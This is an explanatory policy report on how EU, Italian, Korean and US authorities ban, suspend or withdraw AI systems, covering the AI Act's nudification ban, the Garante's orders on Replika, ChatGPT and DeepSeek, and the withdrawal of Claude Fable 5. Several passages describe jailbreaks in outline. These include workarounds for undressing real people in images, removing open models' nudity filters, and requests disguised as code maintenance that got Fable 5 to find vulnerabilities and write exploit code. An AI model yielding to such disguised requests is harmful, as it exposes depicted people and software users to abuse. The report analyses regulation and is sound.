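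A separate rule applies to deployers, which the AI Act defines as businesses, public bodies or people that use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. They break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency may therefore design posters with a badly protected image model, and it does not break the ban if the model accidentally produces a nude image. The agency would break the ban if it bypassed a well-protected model's filters to make a fake nude image of a celebrity. Someone who does this privately at home is not a deployer, so the Act leaves the matter to national criminal law.

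### An undressing app and an image model

Suppose testers try 1,000 times to undress a real person in a photograph, using plain requests and workarounds already circulating online. They test an undressing app, a general image model with strong safeguards, and the same model with weak ones.

| | Undressing app | Image model, strong safeguards | Same model, weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Undressing people | General image editing | General image editing |
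| Successes in 1,000 attempts (invented) | 980 | 3 | 350 |
| Response to a reported workaround | None | Fix within days | No fix after two months |
| Does the ban apply? | Yes, by purpose | Probably not | Almost certainly |
| What would make it lawful | Reliable proof of consent | Nothing more for now | Better filters, or no editing of real people |

A filter is not a workable fix for the app, because an effective one would block everything the app is sold to do. The provider could in theory keep the app lawful for adults by collecting reliable proof of consent from the person in the picture, but a box ticked by the user would hardly count as proof. The app has few lawful uses, so banning the whole system would block almost nothing lawful.

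The two versions of the image model contain the same trained AI and differ only in their filters and in how the company responds to complaints. Those differences decide whether the company may offer the product. The legal position can also change while the model stays the same. If a new way around the filters spreads online and the company ignores it for two months, the well-protected version starts to look like the poorly protected one.

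If three in 1,000 attempts succeed, 100,000 attempts a day would produce 300 images a day. So a low failure rate may not be enough unless the provider also closes accounts that keep trying.

The obvious remedy for the weakly protected model is narrower than a ban. The company can improve the filter, or switch off the editing of real people until it does. Although the rule is listed as a prohibition, for general-purpose systems it works mostly as a duty to maintain good filters, backed by the threat of withdrawal.

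### Open models, jailbreaks and the word "reasonable"

Some open image models, which people download and run themselves, have a separate program as their nudity filter, and users can disable it by changing a few lines of code. A developer may argue that it cannot be held responsible for what strangers do to its work, and that the law in effect bans open image models. The recitals partly address this objection, since corrective measures only have to be reasonable for the system and the way its provider released it, and the recitals give open-source release as an example.

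But the provider is excused only if misuse takes *significant* technical modification, and deleting a few lines is hardly significant. Retraining the model on nude photographs is more likely to count, though people also share small add-on files that have much the same effect and are easy to install. The safest option for an open developer is probably to remove sexual images from the training data, because that safeguard stays with the model after download. However, removing them also makes the model worse at lawful nudes, such as figure drawing.

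It is also unclear whether the ban covers a model released on its own. The AI Act exempts open-source systems from many of its rules but not from Article 5. But Article 5 covers AI *systems*, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system. The recitals mention open-source releases, which suggests lawmakers meant to cover at least some of them. Someone who adds an interface to an open model and offers the result to the public is clearly the provider of a system.

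Companies that run their models on their own servers complain that a duty to "reliably prevent" the images could make every capable image generator illegal, because no filter stops every jailbreak. The recitals use a softer phrase, "sufficiently reduce", which suggests a less strict duty, but the stricter wording is in the binding article. Providers must plan for foreseeable workarounds and correct others once someone reports them. A provider that leaves a known gap open therefore faces much more legal risk than one that failed to predict an ingenious workaround. That seems fair, because a provider controls how fast it reacts, though a universal jailbreak may have no quick fix.

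The law sets no maximum failure rate for "reasonable" safeguards, so a small company cannot easily tell whether it has tested enough. As the state of the art advances, a filter that passes in 2026 may also fail in 2027 without getting any worse. The argument for leaving "reasonable" undefined is that a fixed rate would soon be out of date, and providers could tune their filters to one official test. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so providers have only a draft to go by in the first weeks of the ban.

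This uncertainty encourages overblocking, because a provider risks a large fine under the ban for blocking too little but none for blocking too much. It therefore has a reason to refuse medical images, art and swimwear as well. The recitals leave room for medical uses, clothes try-on tools and artistic nudes that show no identifiable person, but no provider has to offer them.

### How a national authority removes an AI system

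Article 5 of the AI Act makes a system illegal, but an authority still has to get it off the market. The Act provides for withdrawal, which only stops further supply, and recall, which returns the system to the provider or disables it for people who already have it. Switching off a chatbot on the company's own servers achieves both, but recalling a downloadable model has little chance of reaching the copies people have already downloaded.

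Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out their main procedure. This procedure also applies to prohibited systems, according to a recital in the Act (Springlex, 2024).

1. An authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
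2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days.
3. If the problem extends beyond its own country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The company has to correct the problem throughout the EU.
4. If the company does not do enough in time, the authority provisionally restricts, prohibits, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country, and notifies the others.
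5. The Commission and the other countries' authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns an Article 5 prohibition. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take suitable action in their own markets.

If there is an objection, the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified. It has six months from the notification, or 60 days in an Article 5 case. If no one objects, a single country's ban on an undressing app could spread across the EU in little more than a month.

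An authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing an order, though it can skip this in an emergency. It must also give its reasons. Its notice to the other countries must include the company's arguments and identify the kind of breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*.

This procedure gives the company a chance to repair the system first, but it does not require a record of earlier violations. The authority must act after one failed evaluation and one missed deadline. By comparison, Ofcom in Britain needs a court order and normally a continuing breach. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the AI Act even allows an authority to order measures against a system that follows every rule but still presents a risk.

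### The AI Office and the best-known chatbots

The 2026 amendments make the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, responsible for most of the well-known chatbots, in place of national authorities. It alone supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions in areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also supervises AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise systems such as a small company's undressing app built on someone else's model.

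The AI Office can withdraw or recall a system, but its own procedure is likely to be slower. It sends the company preliminary findings before adopting a decision, which gives the company a "reasonable period" to comply instead of a maximum of 15 working days. Before it withdraws a system from a national market, it must notify that country's authority. If a company disobeys, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to step in, but may wait up to four months for an answer.

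These penalties may have little effect on an undressing app run anonymously from abroad. EU product law also lets national authorities and the AI Office order internet companies to restrict access to a website if there is no other effective way to remove a serious risk. Users could get round this with a VPN, as with the national blocks on Grok.

A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. If the company breaks them, the Office can reopen the case and impose a fine. This power would have been useful in early 2026, when Indonesia and the Philippines restored access to Grok after receiving promises. The Office can also order a company to give it access to the system, so it could test the filter itself.

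Grok falls under the AI Office on both grounds, because xAI built the model and X is a designated platform. The recitals make a designated platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point for AI systems inside it. X's assessments had left out Grok, so the Office would have had little to start from in January.

### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, which can underlie many different products, and has been able to use these powers since August 2026. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to determine whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from an independent scientific panel can prompt such an investigation.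 The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

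Under Article 93, the Commission may request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A request for withdrawal only has to meet the general condition that any request be "necessary and appropriate", even though withdrawal is the most drastic option. The provider has a right to be heard, and a court would probably still want strong evidence, because the Commission must always act proportionately. The article sets no deadline for any step and no duration for a withdrawal.

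Withdrawing a model would also affect products that other companies built on it, including those with good filters of their own. That would be hard to defend for nudification, because the AI Office or a national authority could act against the one badly protected product instead. Withdrawal makes more sense for a dangerous capability that filters cannot contain in any product.

### Suspending a service under the Digital Services Act

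The Digital Services Act covers online services whether or not they use AI, and it sets the strictest conditions for cutting off access. Article 51 lets Digital Services Coordinators, the national regulators that help enforce the Act, start the process (official text, Council of the EU). For the largest services, Article 82 lets the Commission ask the coordinator in the company's home country to act (Prighter, *Requests for access restrictions and cooperation with national courts*).

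1. The Commission has used up its other powers to end an infringement, which continues to cause serious harm that no other available power can prevent.
2. The Commission invites comments from interested parties for at least 14 working days, then asks the coordinator to act.
3. The coordinator requires the company's management to submit an action plan and carry it out.
4. If the company falls short, the serious harm continues, and the infringement involves a crime that threatens people's life or safety, the coordinator can ask a court to restrict access temporarily.
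5. The court can restrict access for four weeks. It may let the coordinator extend this by four weeks at a time, up to a maximum number of extensions that the court sets.

A coordinator can also start the process without the Commission, but must then invite comments for at least two weeks before going to court.

The court must restrict the service where the infringement occurs, and may close the company's whole website or app only if a narrower restriction is not technically feasible. The company and others with a legitimate interest can take part in the case. Before each four-week extension, the coordinator must consider how many people would lose access to lawful information and whether they have a good alternative.

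It is unclear whether fake sexual images would meet the requirement of a threat to life or safety. A company could argue that a fake picture, even a criminal one, puts nobody in physical danger. Someone arguing that the requirement is met could cite the recitals to the AI Act's 2026 amendments, which describe such material as sexual violence. That argument would be stronger for images of child abuse.

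This procedure is too slow for a sudden flood of images. The Commission's consultation alone takes almost three weeks, nearly as long as Indonesia's 22-day block of Grok. In an emergency, the regulators would have to rely on interim measures, which can require a company to change a feature while the service stays available.

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have used any of these powers to remove an AI system. This is unsurprising for the AI Act, whose removal powers have applied in full only since August and whose nudification ban has applied for only a few days. The Digital Services Act's suspension power has been available for longer, but nobody has used it on an AI system, probably in large part because so many steps must come first.

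### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). By January 2027 OpenAI must start to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to children or to users' mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

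The designation allows the Commission to start the suspension procedure against ChatGPT. A suspension was already possible in principle, because the search function came under the Act's general rules and the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, could have gone to court without the Commission. The bigger change is that risk assessments and audits should show how well OpenAI's narrower safeguards work, which a court would need to know before it cut off access.

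It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web or answer from the model alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people experience ChatGPT through the chat rather than the search function. They think it can be argued that OpenAI must assess the chat as a related system, but the question is still open.

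What a court may suspend could depend on whether the regulated service is only the search function or includes the chat. If it is only the search function, a court might have to leave the chat running, since OpenAI could presumably switch off one without the other. That would achieve little if the harm came from long private conversations that never used web search. If the service includes the chat, a suspension could address that harm, but many more people would lose a tool they use lawfully. Before any extension, the coordinator would have to weigh that loss and take into account that users could switch to one of several rival chatbots.

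## Italy's orders against Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority has stopped three chatbots under the General Data Protection Regulation, which is older than the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. It acted against Replika in February 2023, ChatGPT in March 2023 and DeepSeek in January 2025. Each order covered everyone in Italy.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed personal data in the EU since 2018. Article 58 of the GDPR lets the Garante limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. Processing covers almost anything a company does with such data, including reading a message that a user types. The Garante told each company to stop processing data about people in Italy. It didn't have to order any of them to close a chatbot,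 because a chatbot can't answer messages without processing them.

In an emergency the Garante's president can issue such an order alone, as happened with Replika and ChatGPT. The order lapses unless the full board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must be held within 30 days. Disobeying it is a crime punishable by three months to two years in prison.

### Replika and the missing age check

Replika, made by the American company Luka, lets users set up a "virtual friend" as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. Journalists had tested the app and reported risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The Garante found in its order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), that Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. The app didn't block users who told the chatbot they were under age, and app store reviewers complained of sexual content. The Garante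 also thought that an app advertised as improving mood could be riskier for vulnerable users.

The alleged violations concerned Luka's handling of personal data. Its privacy policy left out essential information, particularly on how the company used children's data. The GDPR also requires a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for every use of personal data. Luka could not rely on a contract with children, because Italian law does not let minors make one for a service like this.

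The order covered adults too, which the Garante justified by the lack of any age check and by the violations as a whole. The lack of an age check is the better reason, because Luka could not stop processing children's data alone if it didn't know which users were children. But that justifies a ban only until the company adds a check, and a simple one takes days to build. The Garante did not explain why it could not give Luka a short deadline to add one and let adults keep using the app in the meantime.

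Luka blocked Replika in Italy and twice asked the Garante to lift the order. In June it offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy and to move "romantic" ones to a paid version, where a payment card would serve as a further age check. On 22 June, 140 days after the order, the Garante agreed to suspend it on six conditions. Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy, ask for their age, and stop children from immediately entering a different birth date after being turned away. It also had to give people an easy way to object to the use of their data, and submit plans for keeping minors out and for letting users report bad replies. On 14 July Luka told the Garante that it had met all six conditions.

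The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) identifies flaws in those measures. A child who had lied about their age to register could later enter their real birth date in their profile and keep the account. After failing the age check, a user could open a private browser window and register with another email address. Luka had promised software that would recognise minors from what they wrote, but the software reacted only when a user stated outright that they were under 18.

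This time the Garante left the service running and gave Luka 30 days to fix the faults. It also fined the company €5 million for the violations it had found in 2023, according to *AI*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities. The decision suggests that a narrower order could work once Luka had at least a basic check in place. The Garante lists Luka's appeal as pending. In *AI* (2025), it announced that it had opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model.

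### ChatGPT's four weeks offline

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' personal data. The Garante opened an investigation after press reports and ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March. Its order, available in English as the Garante's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), alleged four problems:

- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to other people whose data it had collected.
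- It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave inaccurate information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13.

The Garante again extended the order to everyone because of the missing age check and the violations as a whole. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and offered to cooperate (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). It met the Garante by video on 5 April and asked it to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante set out nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

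| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline in 2023 | Where the change was |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice on how it trains models with personal data, and show it to users when they register or return | 30 April | Website and sign-up page |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data | 30 April | Online form |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or have their data erased if correction is impossible | 30 April | Online tool |
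| Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Legal documents |
| Ask users in Italy for their age and turn away those who say they are minors | 30 April | Login page |
| Submit a plan for proper age verification | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Sign-up process |
| Run an information campaign on radio, television, in newspapers and online | 15 May | Media |

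None of these conditions required OpenAI to retrain or delete its model. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. OpenAI said it had "met or clarified" the Garante's concerns, as quoted in ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

The ban probably made OpenAI act faster. The company met the conditions due in April within 17 days and applied many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. It is much less clear that a ban was needed to get these changes. The GDPR article that allows a ban also lets the Garante order specific changes by a deadline. The Garante used that power on 11 April, but it could have done so on 30 March and left ChatGPT online in the meantime. It does not seem to have asked OpenAI for changes before imposing the ban, whereas Malaysia's regulator sent X two notices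 before blocking Grok.

The case for urgency rested mainly on children, but a 12-year-old could get past the new age check by typing a false birth date. The check did make OpenAI's age limit visible and stop children who answered honestly. Still, if a check this simple was enough to bring ChatGPT back, a short deadline for adding it would probably have achieved nearly as much as the ban.

### Why a filter cannot cure unlawful training

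A good enough filter could in principle have blocked Grok's images, but data protection law also covers what a company does before its system produces any output.

Suppose a woman describes an illness on a public forum, and a company copies her post to train a chatbot. If the company had no legal basis for collecting the post, the violation took place when it copied the post, and a filter that stops the chatbot from mentioning her would not undo it. The company also can't easily remove her post from the trained model, because training spreads the influence of each text across a huge number of numerical values. Every reply, on any topic, then comes from a model built partly with data the company should not have had. On this argument, the fault can't be separated from the rest of the model, so only withdrawing or retraining the model would end it.

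How far the argument goes depends on whether the finished model still contains personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board told authorities to decide this case by case, partly by asking how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If the model does contain personal data, unlawful training may make its later use unlawful as well, and in an extreme case an authority could order the company to erase the model. France's regulator similarly requires a company that trains a model on personal data to analyse the risk that someone could identify people from it, according to DLA Piper (2026). If the company cannot show that it has neutralised the risk, the GDPR also applies to businesses that use the model. Protection against extraction can therefore affect whether later use is lawful, even though it cannot undo the original collection.

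ChatGPT's return is hard to reconcile with the argument that unlawful training made a ban necessary. The Garante had alleged that OpenAI trained its models without a legal basis, and the models were the same when service resumed on 28 April as when the Garante issued its order on 30 March.

A defender of the Garante could answer that it never declared the training lawful. In *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante explained on 12 April that the ban would end because the conditions removed the urgency, and it went on investigating. Notices and opt-outs can also affect whether processing is lawful. A company that relies on legitimate interest must weigh its own interest against those of the people whose data it uses, and it has a better case if they know about the processing and can object. So the changes may have made some of OpenAI's later processing lawful without any change to the model.

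That answer works better for future training than for past training. Someone who first learned in April 2023 that OpenAI had used their data could not have objected before the training. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI*, a law firm's commentary, pointed out it was still unclear whether OpenAI had collected its older training data lawfully, or would delete it on request. The argument about training shows why a filter was not enough, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT had to go offline, because the Garante could investigate the training while people used the service.

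### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante finished its investigation in November 2024 with *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), which fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had not informed people properly and had not verified ages. It also found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante or to run the campaign the Garante had required in April 2023.

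OpenAI met the conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy but, in the Garante's view, neglected the campaign it was due to run afterwards. Luka's promised software for recognising minors was also disappointing. These cases suggest that an authority that wants a condition met may do better to insist on it before lifting the ban.

OpenAI challenged the fine, and the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court held that the Garante no longer had the authority to decide the case, and it did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

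Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main or only EU office. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act on its own territory. On 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante sent Ireland the violations it thought were continuing and kept those it considered finished. The court rejected that division and held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

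*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, argues that this may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish office, which did not exist at the time of the conduct. A company could in theory launch in Europe without an office, break the law, and open one shortly before it is fined. The critique says the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other EU authority has published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. The Garante could appeal, but no higher court appears to have changed the result.

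The ruling does not affect the 2023 ban, because OpenAI had no recognised EU office at that time. It also mentions an exception that lets any national authority take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. Under the GDPR, these can last up to three months. Italy could therefore still suspend ChatGPT in an emergency, while Ireland would normally decide on any fine. This is rather perverse, because Italy can more easily impose a suspension, which affects millions of users, than a fine, which affects only the company.

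### What the ChatGPT ban cost programmers

The ban began suddenly and only in Italy, so economists could compare Italy with its neighbours. For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky collected hourly data on the work of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Programmers use GitHub to store and share code.

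Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days. If output fell by 60 per cent in Italy and by 10 per cent in the other countries, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of 50 percentage points. They assume that, without the ban, Italian output would have followed the same path as output abroad.

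They also looked at daily Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, comparing Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had closely matched it before the ban. Interest in tools for getting round the block rose significantly in Italy. Developers may have lost two days finding a way back to ChatGPT, which would help explain the quick recovery. But the search and Tor figures cover the whole country, so they don't show whether the same developers were using these tools.

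There is good reason to be cautious about the 50 per cent figure. It is an average that includes programmers who never used ChatGPT, which makes it surprisingly large for a chatbot that was four months old. GitHub activity is also an imperfect measure of work, since a programmer may write code on Monday and upload it on Thursday.

A later paper by the same two economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found a more mixed pattern. Less experienced users in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been spending time on poor suggestions from ChatGPT, while experts could quickly tell which ones to use. Together, the papers suggest that the ban briefly disrupted some people's work, but they don't support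 a claim that it halved Italian programmers' output for a month. Neither paper covers students, translators or others who used ChatGPT for something other than code.

The order covered only OpenAI's processing through ChatGPT, so Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy. Banning one deployment disrupted users less than banning the model would have, but it also did less to address how OpenAI had trained it.

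### DeepSeek: a company that denied the law applied

DeepSeek's chatbot came from two Chinese companies, and millions of people downloaded it within days in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the companies what data they collected, on what legal basis, how they trained the model and whether they stored the data in China. They had 20 days to answer, according to the Garante's *AI* (2025).

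The companies behind DeepSeek replied in two days. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they claimed that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante found that the app was gone but the website still worked in Italy, although DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, citing large-scale attacks. The authority judged the reply wholly inadequate and ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data the same day.

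The Garante concluded that DeepSeek offered its service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied, including the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. The law firm Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* adds that DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. The order was definitive rather than temporary, although the Garante opened an investigation at the same time. The Garante does not appear to have lifted the order since.

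The Garante had a better argument for banning DeepSeek than for either of its 2023 bans. An order to publish a notice or add an opt-out works only if the company accepts that it has to obey. OpenAI and Luka both offered changes soon after their bans, but DeepSeek's companies denied that Italian regulators had any authority over them, so a narrower order may not have been worth making.

The same refusal made the ban hard to enforce. The Garante can do little to a company with no office or representative in Europe, and removing an app from Italian stores does not close a website. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download. The order was addressed to the two companies, so it did not stop an Italian business from running a DeepSeek model on its own computers, where no data needs to go to China.

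### South Korea stopped downloads, and governments cleared their own devices

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had similar worries about DeepSeek but chose a narrower measure. From 15 February 2025 the app could no longer be downloaded from the country's app stores, but existing users could keep using it and the website stayed open. The commission advised existing users not to enter personal information.

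The Korean regulator could be patient because DeepSeek had appointed a local representative and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. The app returned to the stores on 28 April, after about ten weeks, with a revised privacy policy. The suspension lasted more than twice as long as Italy's ban on ChatGPT, but existing users kept their access throughout.

Existing users also got no protection beyond the advice to be careful. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on 10 April, nearly eight weeks after new downloads had ended. Stopping downloads limits how many more people a problem reaches, so it works well when the harm grows with the number of users,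 but it doesn't protect someone who already has the app and types in medical questions every day.

Other governments restricted DeepSeek only on their own devices. Texas banned it from state-owned devices on 31 January 2025, and on 4 February Australia ordered federal agencies to remove it from their systems. Taiwan barred its public agencies from using it, and several South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers. Their main concern was that official information might reach the Chinese government.

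These bans are much easier to justify than a national one. A government that decides what software its staff may use is acting as an employer, so it doesn't have to prove that DeepSeek broke any law. Civil servants can use another chatbot at work, and everyone else keeps access, so the ban can last for years with little disruption. But such a ban protects only the government's own information, and even that protection fails if an official copies a document into DeepSeek on a private phone.

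## The 19-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Italy's Garante published its orders and the conditions for lifting them, but the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter on 12 June 2026. The letter barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and contained no details of the security problem. Anthropic switched both products off for everyone that night. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter filter, after Anthropic had made several promises to the government.

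### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share a model, on 9 June. Anthropic considers that model better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use to break into a program. The company released Fable 5, which has stronger filters, to the public and limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners.

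The government had tested Fable 5 before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials also approved the release, Dawn reported. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that the government knew of the planned release and did not object.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had used requests that resembled ordinary code maintenance, and Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

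Accounts of 12 June differ. Officials say they spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down. The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

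The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). It did not order a global shutdown. But blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough to comply. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that under American export rules, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States has in effect exported it to that person's home country. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to provide the models to an Indian engineer in Texas on a work visa, but not to a colleague with a green card, which gives permanent residence.

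The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking was even harder for business customers, many of whom connect their own software to the model, so Anthropic may see a company's account but not the person behind a request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that their systems could cause a breach by automatically passing on a foreign employee's request.

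Even a good nationality check would have left Anthropic exposed to the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" that the letter threatened for violations. If a million foreign users tried to log in and the check stopped 99 per cent of them, 10,000 would still get through.

So Anthropic decided to cut off Americans as well, but the result was what officials had asked for that afternoon. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein thought this might shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Customers lost Anthropic's best public model but could still use its others, including the next best, Claude Opus 4.8.

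### The two accounts

Officials mostly made their case through the press. One told FOX Business that Anthropic had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic gave its version that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

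| | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak opened up | The full hacking ability of Mythos | A few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known |
| What other models can do | They fall short of Mythos, so they are no threat | Several can find the same vulnerabilities |
| How Anthropic responded | It refused to fix the fault or pause access | It never refused a fix, and officials gave it no details at first |
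| The right response | Export controls, as a last resort | No recall over one narrow jailbreak |

Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that one such jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases. That logic is probably right, but it doesn't help Anthropic's case much if the jailbreak was as broad as officials claimed.

In his letter, Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Another official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. Such a pause could make sense even for a modest jailbreak, because attackers can no longer enter a repaired system in the same way. It would also end once the repairs were finished. But when Lutnick lifted the order,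 Reuters reported Anthropic's commitments as the reasons and did not mention completed repairs.

The order had some defenders outside government. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026), a hostile account, describes technology investors who supported it. A policy expert told FOX Business that a company that leads the debate on AI safety, then seems reluctant to deal with a safety concern, should expect a tough response. Neither source offers technical evidence. Anthropic's own conduct gives the government a better argument. The company had kept earlier Mythos models from wide release because of their hacking ability, so once someone found a flaw in the safeguards, officials had some reason to act before they knew how serious it was.

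The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic makes the motives for the order hard to judge. In March, the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

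### What the government never published

The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. The government never published the evidence behind it, whether Amazon's findings or an assessment of its own. We Got This Covered reported that a White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, but the agency's analysis is not public either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence without explaining which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

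Members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, about this in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). He pointed to the government's own evaluation and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. No other department had to approve the letter.

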